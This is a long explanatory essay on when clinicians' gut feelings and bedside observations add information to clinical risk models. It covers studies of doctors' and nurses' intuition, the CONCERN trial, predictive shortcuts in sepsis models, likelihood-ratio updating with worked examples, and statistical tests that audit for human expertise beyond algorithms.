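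None of these figures shows whether a doctor's feelings add anything to a model. Urbane, Petrosina and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing this in *Integrating Clinical Signs at Presentation and Clinician's Non-analytical Reasoning in Prediction Models*. They built one formula from six clinical signs and another from four signs plus the doctor's gut feeling and sense of reassurance, then tested both on 188 children at six other hospitals. They compared the formulas by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a formula gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The formula with signs alone reached 0.69, and the one that included the doctor's feelings reached 0.75. The feelings therefore added information that the chosen signs had missed, although they might have added less to a formula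 with more signs or with laboratory results.

Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a simple rule for general practice that also includes gut feeling. It clears a child who has none of four features: breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5 °C, diarrhoea between the ages of one and two and a half, and a gut feeling in the doctor. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%.

### Overall impressions of adults

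Doctors' impressions have also done well against scores for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Penaloza and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of the Unstructured Clinician Gestalt, the Wells Score, and the Revised Geneva Score*, analysed 1,038 emergency patients with a suspected clot. The doctors' unaided estimates had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the Wells score and 0.66 for the revised Geneva score. The Wells score adds three points if the doctor thinks a clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis, while the revised Geneva score doesn't include the doctor's opinion. The methods that relied more on the doctor's overall view therefore did better. However, both scores are short checklists, and a model with hundreds of inputs would be harder to outperform.

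*Signs and symptoms of serious illness in adults with acute abdominal pain*, a systematic review, similarly found that the clinician's overall diagnosis was the strongest warning of serious illness. Most individual signs, including some taught in textbooks, had little or no diagnostic value. It would therefore be a mistake to override a model based on a single sign just because a textbook lists it.

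### When nurses worry

Hospital nurses spend more time with patients than doctors do, and many warning systems let them call for help just because they are worried. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Nurses Worry* that it is not always clear what counts as worry. An earlier review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found 37 signs and symptoms that prompted nurses' worry and reported that nurses often described being worried before vital signs changed. But that evidence was retrospective, and knowing that a patient later collapsed makes it easy to remember having worried.

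In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and whenever it changed, so the study did not rely on their memory. The ratings covered 31,159 patient-shifts and stayed out of the medical record. A rating of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and a rating of 4 had a ratio of 40.4. Such transfers were rare, at 0.15% per patient-day, so even after a rating of 4 the risk was 5.8%.

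One difficulty is that nurses act on their worry. When a rating rose to 3 or 4 during a shift, the nurse called a doctor or other prescriber at least 97% of the time, and some transfers may have happened because the nurse was persuasive. Romero-Brufau and colleagues therefore asked reviewers who did not know the ratings to read the records of 492 suspected deteriorations. The reviewers agreed in 77% of cases that the patient was getting significantly worse. But they read only cases that nurses had flagged, so this figure does not measure how many deteriorating patients the nurses missed. Nobody ran a warning score on the same patients either, so it is unclear whether the nurses' worry would have added anything to one.

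Experience made less difference in these studies than one might expect. At Mayo, reviewers confirmed 68% of the alarms raised by nurses in their first year and 79% of those raised by more experienced nurses. In Riga, the likelihood ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, but the intervals overlap widely. Senior doctors had fewer gut feelings that contradicted their own assessment in Belgium and more gut feelings overall in England, but their gut feelings were no more accurate in either country. Among the intensive care staff, nurses caught 90% of the positive cultures and senior doctors 75%, a difference that chance could explain. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that intuition improves only when people learn how their cases turned out. A doctor can practise for 20 years without learning what happened to the children they sent home, so seniority alone is a weak reason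 to trust an override.

### Reading worry from the chart

Mayo's nurses had to fill in a form, but Rossetti and her collaborators use a system called CONCERN to estimate nurses' worry from the way they chart. Much charting is compulsory and looks the same for every patient, so it gives little clue to who is getting worse. But a worried nurse checks a patient more often and at unusual times. Suppose a ward takes vital signs every four hours, and a nurse charts extra sets at two and three in the morning. The timing suggests concern even if every reading is normal.

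The developers trained the model on structured entries and nurses' written comments from 217,166 hospital stays between 2015 and 2019. It learned which patterns tended to be followed within 24 hours by death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an emergency call or a move to intensive care. Every hour, it updates a green, yellow or red marker that the whole care team can see beside the patient's name.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 74 wards and intensive care units in four US hospitals. Half the units, chosen at random, showed the CONCERN marker, and the rest continued usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays between October 2020 and October 2022, and *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died on units with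 the marker and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the hazard of death was 36% lower (confidence interval 22% to 47%). Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, as one would expect if teams were acting sooner.

This is unusually good evidence, because few warning systems have been tested in a randomised trial. The size of the effect is less certain. According to Rossetti and colleagues' preprint, the analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first bad event. It would not have counted the death of someone who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later, and the CONCERN units had more of these unexpected transfers. This could explain part of the gap in deaths. Rossetti is also a named inventor on a patent application for the technology.

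The trial supports taking nurses' concern seriously, but it did not test nurses overriding a model. CONCERN used their concern as input to a model and showed it to colleagues who might otherwise have missed it. The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so nobody knows whether asking nurses to rate their concern from 0 to 4 would have saved as many lives.

### The BioButton pilot

In 2023, UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton, a small chest sensor that continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who described judging patients by the look and feel of their skin, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and often led to no useful finding. Managers had told the nurses that it might help detect bleeding strokes early, a particular danger for these patients. Beebe objected that the first signs of such a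 stroke may be slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking the patient, which the device did not measure. By the time its readings changed, she said, the patient could be close to death.

The pilot ended after about a year. Beebe said the hospital found that nurses were noticing trouble much faster than the device in the patients who were really sick. UC Davis Health said it had tested the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided against it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over current monitoring. The hospital did not say whether nurses had been faster, and neither it nor Beebe gave figures. Both had a position to defend, since Beebe represents the nurses' union, which had questioned the device before it arrived, and the hospital had called the device "transformational".

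The BioButton was limited for strokes because it measured only three vital signs, and measuring them more often could not have fixed that. A hospital could add regular checks of speech and alertness. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical patients, recommends pairing the sensors with routine assessments by nurses.

### What models now take from clinicians

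Software has access to more and more of what clinicians know. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in ordinary language. One physician there credited it with finding critical information in a cancer patient's file, which helped a team including six pathologists reach a diagnosis. Many hospitals also use programs that listen to a visit and draft the note. The recording or transcript can preserve some of how a patient answered, which used to be lost when the visit ended. It still won't include grey skin unless someone mentions it aloud.

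Sometimes the information a model misses is already in its data. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, studied why Black patients with arthritic knees report more pain than other patients. The standard grading of their X-rays accounted for only 9% of the gap. A neural network trained to predict patients' pain reports from the same X-rays accounted for 43%. A doctor who believed the patients over the grade would often have been right, and developers could build a model that matched that judgment by training it on the patients' reports.

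Models also learn from what clinicians do. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle. A model can learn that patients who get this test often turn out to have had a heart attack, even if it never receives the result. In a 2021 study, which they summarise in *Behind the paper*, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well such clues predict outcomes. They trained models on billing details from nearly 43 million stays at 973 US hospitals. The models had information about the patient, the provider and the services staff had used, but no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. They still predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full record.

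Yang and colleagues call a model's reliance on clinicians' suspicion a predictive shortcut. Training rewards a model for reducing its average error, and a doctor's suspicion reduces error just as well as a sign of disease does. An order for a blood test may already be in the record when the model makes its prediction, so the prediction is legitimate, unlike one that uses information from the future. But the order exists only because somebody was worried, so the model may work much less well for a hospital that buys it to warn staff before they suspect anything.

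The effect can be large, as it was in an early version of Epic's sepsis model. Researchers reported in 2024 that the model's AUC was 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. The updated version did far better in the 2026 study of four health systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The range was 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers ignored everything after the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, which can reveal poor circulation.

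So the updated model does not seem to depend much on those orders. It might still depend on earlier suspicion, because staff may worry for hours before they order anything and take extra readings that the model uses. Yang and colleagues also warn against treating a drop in AUC as an exact measure of what the clinicians contributed, since leaving out later predictions changes which patients and moments the test covers.

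A doctor who consults such a model can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose she dislikes the look of a patient's skin and orders a lactate test, and the order raises the sepsis score. Part of the higher score reflects her own suspicion, so it is not a fully independent second opinion. A score may also be low because nobody has looked closely enough at the patient to order the tests that would raise it. A nurse who then notices something wrong has more reason than usual to speak up. A score that reflects one clinician's suspicion can still inform a colleague who has not yet seen the patient, and CONCERN relies on this.

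## How far should one extra finding move the estimate?

If a doctor orders tests because she is worried about a patient, and those orders raise the patient's risk score, she should not count all of that worry again when she adjusts the score. She needs to know how much of it the score doesn't already reflect. Probability theory has an exact rule for this, but one of the numbers it requires is usually missing.

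The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 4% risk is the same as odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, write the rule as

new odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio.

For a finding f in a patient with inputs x, the likelihood ratio is

P(f | outcome, x) / P(f | no outcome, x).

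The numerator of the likelihood ratio is the share with the finding among patients who have inputs x and will have the outcome. The denominator is the share with the finding among patients who have the same inputs and will not have the outcome. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds converts them back to a risk.

A clinician who starts from the model's estimate needs the finding's likelihood ratio among patients with the same model inputs. If the finding tends to accompany one of those inputs, the estimate already partly reflects it. This is easy to overlook because people usually describe how telling a finding is across all patients.

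### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital has a sepsis model with one input, whether the patient's blood pressure is low. Of 1,000 patients with normal pressure, 40 have sepsis, so the model gives each of them a 4% risk. Of 350 patients with low pressure, 110 have sepsis, so it gives each of them a 31% risk. The action threshold is 10%. A nurse notices that a patient with normal blood pressure has cold hands.

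A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9. The patient's odds are 1 to 24, so cold hands would need a likelihood ratio of at least 24/9, or 2.67, to raise the risk to 10%. The nurse looks up the sign and finds a ratio of 6, which would raise the risk to 20% and justify treatment. The ratio of 6 comes from the bottom row of this table.

| Patients | Cold hands, with sepsis | Cold hands, without sepsis | Likelihood ratio |
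|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 2 of 40 (5%) | 24 of 960 (2.5%) | 2 |
| Low blood pressure | 88 of 110 (80%) | 96 of 240 (40%) | 2 |
| All patients | 90 of 150 (60%) | 120 of 1,200 (10%) | 6 |

Among patients with the same blood pressure as hers, the likelihood ratio is 2. The new odds are 2 to 24, a risk of 7.7%, so the decision not to treat stands. Counting gives the same result, since 2 of the 26 patients with normal pressure and cold hands have sepsis. The ratio of 6 is correct for patients in general, but it is that high mostly because cold hands tend to occur with low blood pressure, which the model has already used.

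A finding that overlaps with the model's inputs is usually weaker evidence, though some inputs make a finding stronger evidence. For example, drowsiness is common in patients who have had sedatives, whether or not they have sepsis. If the model's inputs show that a patient has had none, sedatives can't explain the drowsiness, so its likelihood ratio for sepsis among similar patients is higher than the general figure.

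A second or third finding needs the same care, because its ratio has to come from patients who share the inputs and the findings already counted. Cold hands, mottled skin and a weak pulse can all come from the same poor circulation, and a patient with one of them is likely to have the others whatever the cause. If each has a ratio of 3 among patients with the same inputs, multiplying them gives 27, which would take a 4% risk to 53% but can count the same evidence more than once.

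### When the finding is reassuring

A reassuring finding has a ratio below 1. Suppose a different model gives a man a 20% risk of sepsis, again with a threshold of 10%, and the doctor finds him sitting up, joking and eating his lunch. His odds are 1 to 4 and must fall below 1 to 9 before she can withhold treatment. So the ratio must be below 0.44, which means patients with sepsis would have to look this well less than half as often as patients without it.

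If the likelihood ratio for joking over lunch is 0.3 across all patients, this patient's risk falls to 7% and the clinician could withhold treatment. But patients who joke over lunch also tend to have a normal pulse and blood pressure, and the model has already used both. If the ratio is 0.6 among patients with the same model inputs, his risk is 13% and he should still get the treatment.

Strong evidence against sepsis is harder to find than strong evidence for it. A worrying sign can be strong evidence even if few patients with sepsis have it, as long as almost nobody else does. But a reassuring sign with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 must be absent in at least nine out of ten patients with sepsis. To check that, a doctor would need to know how often patients with sepsis look well, including those who look well at first and collapse later at home. Even in Riga, where doctors' reassurance about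 feverish children seemed to be strong evidence, the true ratio could have been as weak as 0.45, which would not quite be enough here.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People often fail to allow for overlap. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a physician who does not realise that an AI recommendation already reflects key test results, and so counts them again. They show mathematically that a person who treats overlapping information as independent can make worse decisions with a weak but informative AI than with none, although a perfect reasoner never would.

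In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 radiologists who estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without predictions from an algorithm published in 2019. The algorithm and the radiologists used the same image, so their assessments overlapped heavily, but the radiologists updated their estimates as if the two were independent. In 22.5% of readings, accounting for the overlap would have moved the estimate in the opposite direction from ignoring it.

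A prediction that would support a diagnosis on its own can make a clinician less confident once she has seen the X-ray. Suppose 20% of X-rays show an abnormality, so a prediction of 40% would normally raise the estimate. If a radiologist sees a shadow so obvious that she would expect the algorithm to return 80%, and it returns 40%, she should become less confident, because 40% is low for an X-ray that looks like this one.

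The radiologists also gave the algorithm too little weight. According to *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, when an AI is weak and largely redundant, someone who ignores the overlap between its information and their own may do better by trusting it less than its accuracy warrants. They still count the shared information twice, but doing so causes less harm.

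Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists, not a definitive diagnosis, and reading an X-ray is a different task from predicting sepsis. But the danger at the bedside is similar. A doctor's overall impression of a patient includes the age, pulse and laboratory results that the model used. If she averages her impression with the model's estimate, or adds the two, she counts those facts twice. It is safer to start from the estimate and add only what the model lacked, such as the cold hands.

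### Why the right ratio is usually missing

Even for common tests, researchers seldom publish the ratio that the rule requires. Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025), in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*, describe a patient with a swollen calf. The doctor estimates the risk of a leg clot with a checklist, orders an ultrasound and looks up the published accuracy of ultrasound. The checklist accounts for this patient's swelling and tenderness, but the published accuracy is an average over many kinds of patients. Combining the two gives the right answer only if the scan's result depends on nothing about the patient except whether there is a clot. That is unlikely, because severe clots are often easier to detect and the checklist partly reflects severity. Statisticians have raised versions of this objection since the 1970s, yet highly cited papers still define a test's accuracy without reference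 to the patient's other characteristics.

The ratio is even harder to estimate for bedside signs. Estimating it requires records of both the sign and the model's inputs for the same patients, and staff often do not record the sign. When a model has hundreds of inputs, hardly any two patients share them all, so one cannot simply count similar patients as in the invented hospital.

Researchers can estimate the ratio statistically, but small samples exaggerate it. Nieboer and colleagues had a prostate cancer calculator with three inputs and wanted to add a new blood marker. They had the marker for 1,243 men at five European sites, so they used one site at a time to add it and tested the result at the other four. Ranking improved, with the AUC rising from 0.69 to about 0.74. However, their fullest version of the conditional ratio required ten estimated quantities, from as few as 108 men, and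 its predictions were much too extreme. A simpler method kept the calculator's old score as a single number:

new log odds = a + b × (old log odds) + c × (marker).

With only three quantities to estimate, the formula gave predictions that were about right on average but still varied considerably between sites. A hospital that began charting cold hands could use the same formula.

For a sign that is either present or absent, c also gives an adjusted odds ratio, eᶜ, which compares the odds of the outcome with and without the sign among patients with the same score. Published studies report adjusted odds ratios much more often than conditional likelihood ratios, so a clinician may have to use the odds ratio instead. It is close to the likelihood ratio when the sign is rare, but too high when the sign is common. In the invented hospital, the likelihood ratio for cold hands is 2 at both normal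 and low blood pressure. The odds ratio is 2.05 among patients with normal pressure, few of whom have cold hands, but 6 among patients with low pressure, in whom the sign is common.

How far a finding should move the estimate also depends on the other variables in the study. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* recommends judging a marker by what it adds to an existing model, not by how well it predicts alone. For example, gut feeling about English children with coughs added little once researchers had adjusted for other signs. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, found in simulations that a new risk factor improved accuracy less when the existing model was accurate or when the factor was rare.

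If no suitable study exists, the clinician has to guess. She can picture 100 patients with this chart who have sepsis and 100 with the same chart who do not, and ask how many in each group would have cold hands. The published ratio for all patients is usually a sensible upper limit for a worrying sign. It is then worth working out how large the ratio needs to be:

ratio needed = [t / (1 − t)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)],

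where p is the model's estimate and t is the action threshold. With a threshold of 10%, an estimate of 1% needs a ratio of 11, so a sign with a general ratio of 6 will almost certainly fall short. An estimate of 8% needs only 1.28, and a modest sign will do.

A finding can also be so strong that overlap hardly matters. If its ratio is 40 across all patients, overlap could reduce that to 4 and the finding would still move a 4% estimate past the threshold. Meehl's broken leg is an extreme case where nobody needs to know the exact ratio.

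The decision is difficult when some plausible ratios are above the one needed to justify treatment and others are below it. Suppose the nurse had no table and, having seen the cold hands, thought ratios of 2 and 6 equally likely. Averaging the two resulting risks, 7.7% and 20%, gives about 14%, which would justify treatment. If she thought 2 much more likely, the average would be too low. Writing out the calculation lets colleagues see and dispute her assumption, but it does not show that the assumption is right.

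### Doubts about the estimate itself

All of this takes the model's 4% as given. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 ovarian cancer models and found that their estimates for the same patient often differed widely, which is a good reason to question such figures. When they varied only the sample of 400 training patients and kept the method, measurements and hospital fixed, the middle 95% of estimates for one patient spanned 22 percentage points on average. With 10,000 training patients, the span fell to 4 points, so almost all of the 39-point span across the full set of models came from differences in method, measurement and hospital.

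A conventional confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that more data can reduce, so a narrow one can make an estimate look more certain than it is. The full spread may be wider than 39 points, because Barreñada and colleagues never varied the six inputs. However, 37% of the tumours in their data were malignant, and the spread tends to be smaller for rarer outcomes.

Doubt about the model does not show which way to move the estimate. Suppose the nurse thinks a better model would be equally likely to give her patient 2% or 6%. Her best estimate is still 4%, and cold hands still need a ratio of 2.67. Her doubt is a good reason to measure the blood pressure again or order another test, but it does not make sepsis more likely. If she decides the model is worthless for this patient, she should fall back on the rate in a broader group, such as everyone on the ward. That rate could be higher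 or lower than 4%, and it does not depend on what she already wanted to do.

Software can also identify unreliable estimates without showing how to correct them. *Toward Clinically Useful AI* describes a 2020 study of the GRACE score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of death after a heart attack. The researchers built a second model from the same data and ranked patients by how much the two models disagreed. For the 1% with the greatest disagreement, the original score performed little better than random guessing. A doctor who knows her patient is in that 1% has reason to set the score aside, but she still doesn't know whether the patient's risk is higher or lower than the score suggested. Barreñada and colleagues consider withholding uncertain predictions a good start, but note that such methods miss some sources of uncertainty.

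### Low risk because of treatment

An accurate estimate can also mislead, because most models learn from patients whom doctors were already treating. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls what such a model predicts the risk "under current care". British family doctors use one such model, QRISK3, to help decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Its developers did not account for people in their data who started statins during the follow-up. Someone's estimate may therefore be low partly because similar people later took statins, which is not a reason for that person to go without them.

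Entering "no treatment" into a model does not show what a treated patient's risk would be without treatment. PREDICT, a model from New Zealand, gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication a 15% risk of heart disease or stroke within five years. Changing only the medication entry lowers her estimate to 11%, but stopping the pills would not make her safer. People who take them tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, so the lower figure comes from healthier people.

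The best-known example comes from a US project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could identify low-risk pneumonia patients whom doctors could treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one program learned to rate patients with a history of asthma as less likely to die. These patients did die less often, which the paper attributes to hospitals usually sending them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Keeping them at home because of the low estimate would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

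The team never deployed its most accurate model, a neural network. They assumed it had learned the asthma pattern too, and worried more about similar patterns they could not see. They chose a simpler formula whose asthma weight they could change by hand. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on 14,199 of the patients, 1,542 of whom had died, asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

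The doctors had been less certain of the explanation than the 2015 paper suggests. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) reports that they said asthmatic patients had probably received faster and more intensive treatment, but also thought these patients probably paid more attention to their breathing and sought help sooner. The explanation affects how far to move the estimate. If asthmatic patients did well because of intensive care, the benefit would disappear at home, but some of it would remain if they did well partly because they arrived earlier in the illness. Nobody could distinguish between these explanations using the death rate alone.

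A doctor who admitted an asthmatic patient despite a low estimate would have been right to do so, even though the model already included asthma as an input. The doctor knew how the data had come about, and the updating rule has no likelihood ratio for that. A general suspicion that treatment has distorted an estimate does not show which way to adjust it, because the risk without the usual treatment is higher than the estimate if that treatment helps and lower if it does harm. For the asthmatic patients, the doctors had a good idea of which way to adjust the estimate but not by how much. Caruana and colleagues could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, but the size of any increase would have rested on expert opinion.

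Van Geloven and colleagues recommend models that estimate a patient's risk under each option, such as hospital admission or treatment at home. Randomised trials are the most reliable source for such estimates, but they are often too small and too selective. Using ordinary records requires assumptions about why some patients got the treatment and others did not. Without such a model, a low estimate is much better evidence that patients do well with their usual care than that they would do well without it.

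## How can we test whether clinicians know something the model does not?

Hospitals record what clinicians decide, so researchers can test whether a doctor notices something real that the model lacks, even if they don't know what it is. They can't calculate a likelihood ratio for a sign that staff never record, but they can compare patients for whom the model has the same inputs. If the doctor does notice something real, the patients she admits should fare worse than those she sends home.

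### Swapping the decisions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Take two patients with identical inputs, one admitted and one sent home, and suppose that only the admitted patient turns out to have needed the hospital. One such pair could be luck. But if doctors know nothing beyond the inputs, they should get such pairs the wrong way round as often as the right way round. In symbols, the test looks for evidence against

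Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that the outcome Y and the doctor's decision Ŷ are unrelated among patients with the same inputs X. A computer swaps the decisions within randomly chosen pairs, repeats this 1,000 times, and checks how often the shuffled decisions fit the outcomes as well as the real ones did.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. To decide whether such a bleed is dangerous enough for admission, many emergency doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a formula from 2000 that gives each patient a score from 0 to 23. Its nine inputs are two blood results, blood pressure, pulse, sex, heart failure, liver disease, fainting and black stools. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The formula has no input for blood-thinning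 drugs, which can make bleeding worse, but a doctor can ask about them.

About 42% of patients had a bad outcome, which the study defined as needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and being readmitted within 30 days.

Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. Most pairs were uninformative because the doctors made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. In 44 pairs, both the decisions and the outcomes differed, and the doctors admitted the right patient in 42 of them. When the researchers paired nearly all the patients, the doctors were right in 66 such pairs and wrong in 4, although 265 of the 1,808 pairs did not match exactly. None of the 1,000 reshuffles of decisions within pairs did as well as the real decisions. The result doesn't depend on how one weighs missed cases against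 unnecessary admissions, because any swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one of each.

The test can show that doctors knew something the model didn't, but not what it was. In the bleeding study, it could have been a subtle impression of the patient or just a list of medications. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) combined a similar test of college advisers with qualitative evidence about what they learned from meeting students.

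### Knowing more and doing worse

The doctors might have seemed to add nothing if judged only on accuracy. The table compares their decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a given score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a bad outcome whom the rule admits, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it sends home.

| Rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
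|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule would send home 27% of the patients who go on to have a bad outcome, which no hospital would accept. Accuracy counts a missed bleed and an unnecessary night in hospital as equal errors, but the doctors clearly considered the missed bleed worse. At the one cut-off that matched their sensitivity, the score did slightly worse than the doctors. So part of their poor accuracy reflects caution rather than bad judgement.

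Doctors can also have good information and combine it badly, as the pathologists in Einhorn's study did. Alur and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show that an expert who does this can predict less accurately than an algorithm while still having information unavailable to the algorithm. In a version with simple numbers, suppose the severity of a bleed is the sum of two numbers. The risk model has only the first, which is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3. The doctor can see both the first and the second, which is −1 or 1.

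The model's best guess is the number it has, which is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. The doctor treats each number as just a good or bad sign and counts it as −1 or 1. She is exactly right about half the patients and off by 2 for the other half, so her average squared error is 2. She does worse than the model, but adding her reading of the second number to the model's guess would give the right answer every time.

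### Groups that no algorithm can split

Identical pairs become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the same nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a few people. A researcher who tests that many small groups will find some striking results by chance. Grouping patients by their total score gives bigger groups, and doctors' decisions still tracked outcomes at most scores. But this shows only that doctors add something to this score, because a better formula might get the same information from the same nine inputs.

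Their solution is to choose a class of algorithms, such as all small decision trees, and look for groups of patients within which no algorithm in the class can predict who will do badly. Patients in such a group may differ on paper, but none of these algorithms can make use of the differences. Formally, a group S is indistinguishable, to within a small tolerance α, if

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

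for every algorithm f in the class. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero when there is no such tendency.

Once every patient belongs to one of these groups, the method predicts the outcome in each group from the doctor's decision alone, with a fitted line γ + βŶ. The main theorem says that in every group

E[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α,

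where E is the average over the group. Using the doctor's decision therefore gives a smaller squared error than any algorithm in the class, by at least 4 Cov², minus an allowance of 2α for groups that are not perfectly indistinguishable.

Consider an invented group of 100 patients, 20 of whom will have a bad outcome. No algorithm in the class can tell them apart, so, as in the mottled-skin example, none can beat a prediction of 20% for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.16. The doctor admits 50 patients, 16 of whom do badly, and discharges 50, of whom 4 do badly. Someone who knows her decisions can predict 32% for the first 50 and 8% for the others. The error is then

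½ (0.32 × 0.68) + ½ (0.08 × 0.92) = 0.1456,

an improvement of 0.0144. To check this against the theorem, note that 16% of the patients were both admitted and did badly. If her decisions were unrelated to the outcome, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The covariance is the difference, 0.06, and 4 × 0.06² = 0.0144.

The 4 comes from the proof, in which a fitted line reduces the squared error by Cov² divided by the variance of the doctor's decisions. That variance is at most ¼ because the decisions stay between 0 and 1. It is exactly ¼ when she admits half the group, as she does in this example, so the gain here equals the guaranteed minimum. The allowance can easily cancel out a gain of this size. With α at 0.01, the allowance would be 0.02, and the theorem would guarantee no gain.

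The theorem also requires someone to translate the doctor's decisions into sensible probabilities. Treating each admission as a 100% risk and each discharge as a 0% risk would give an error of 0.38, because 34 of the admitted patients did well and four of the discharged patients did badly. This is more than twice the error from ignoring her decisions. The result therefore supports using her judgement as another input, as Dawes and colleagues recommended, rather than as a replacement for the estimate.

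Whether the doctor's knowledge should change anyone's treatment depends on the action threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the hospital would admit all 100 patients without her, but with her it could send home the 50 whose estimated risk she has lowered to 8%. At a threshold of 5%, it should admit everyone whatever she thinks. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure information by how much it could improve the best available decision. At the 10% threshold, a needed admission does nine units of good for each unit of harm an unneeded one does. Admitting everyone then has a net benefit of 20 × 9 − 80 = 100 units, while sending those 50 patients home raises it to 16 × 9 − 34 = 110. At the 5% threshold, a needed admission does 19 units of good and the totals are 300 and 270, so her information adds nothing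 to the decision even though it is just as accurate as before.

### What the bleeding patients showed

For the real patients, Alur and colleagues used decision trees with at most three levels of yes-or-no splits, and gave them the nine inputs and the score itself. They found seven groups of patients that such trees could not usefully divide. In 724 patients they had set aside, the doctors' decisions still tracked outcomes within these groups, so the doctors apparently had information that no tree of this kind could extract from those inputs.

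Adding the doctors' decisions reduced the overall error only slightly, from a squared error of 0.1442 (95% confidence interval 0.1278 to 0.1609) when predicting the average outcome in each group to 0.1362 (0.1211 to 0.1541). The researchers did not consider this a significant gain. Both methods made predictions for the same 724 patients, so comparing their errors patient by patient might have been more sensitive than comparing two wide intervals. The 42-to-2 count is still strong evidence that doctors know something, but their knowledge may make little difference on average.

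Doctors' judgement may make more difference if a hospital asks for it selectively. For each of seven patient groups, the hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decision to the doctor, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy left only the group where doctors' judgement seemed to add most to the doctors, and automated 86% of decisions. Under this policy, 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission were admitted, compared with 77.0% when doctors made every decision. But sensitivity was also lower, at 97.4% compared with 99.7%.

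Suppose 420 of 1,000 patients will have a bad outcome. The doctors would send home about one of the 420, and the policy would send home about 11, but it would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions, or 14 for each additional missed case. Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use, since guidelines recommend a sensitivity of at least 99%. The estimates are also uncertain. About 300 of the 724 patients would have had a bad outcome, so the difference in sensitivity amounts to roughly seven people, and the researchers compared the policies on the same patients they used to report the results. A much more cautious policy automated decisions only for the highest-risk group, 7.6% of patients, by admitting all of them. This did not change the number of errors, because the doctors had already admitted them all.

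These results hold only for the algorithms in the chosen class. The paired test is broader because it covers any algorithm limited to the nine inputs, but hospitals now have models with hundreds of inputs. A model that also took blood thinners into account might remove much of the doctors' advantage, but nobody has run the test on these patients against a model that uses the full record.

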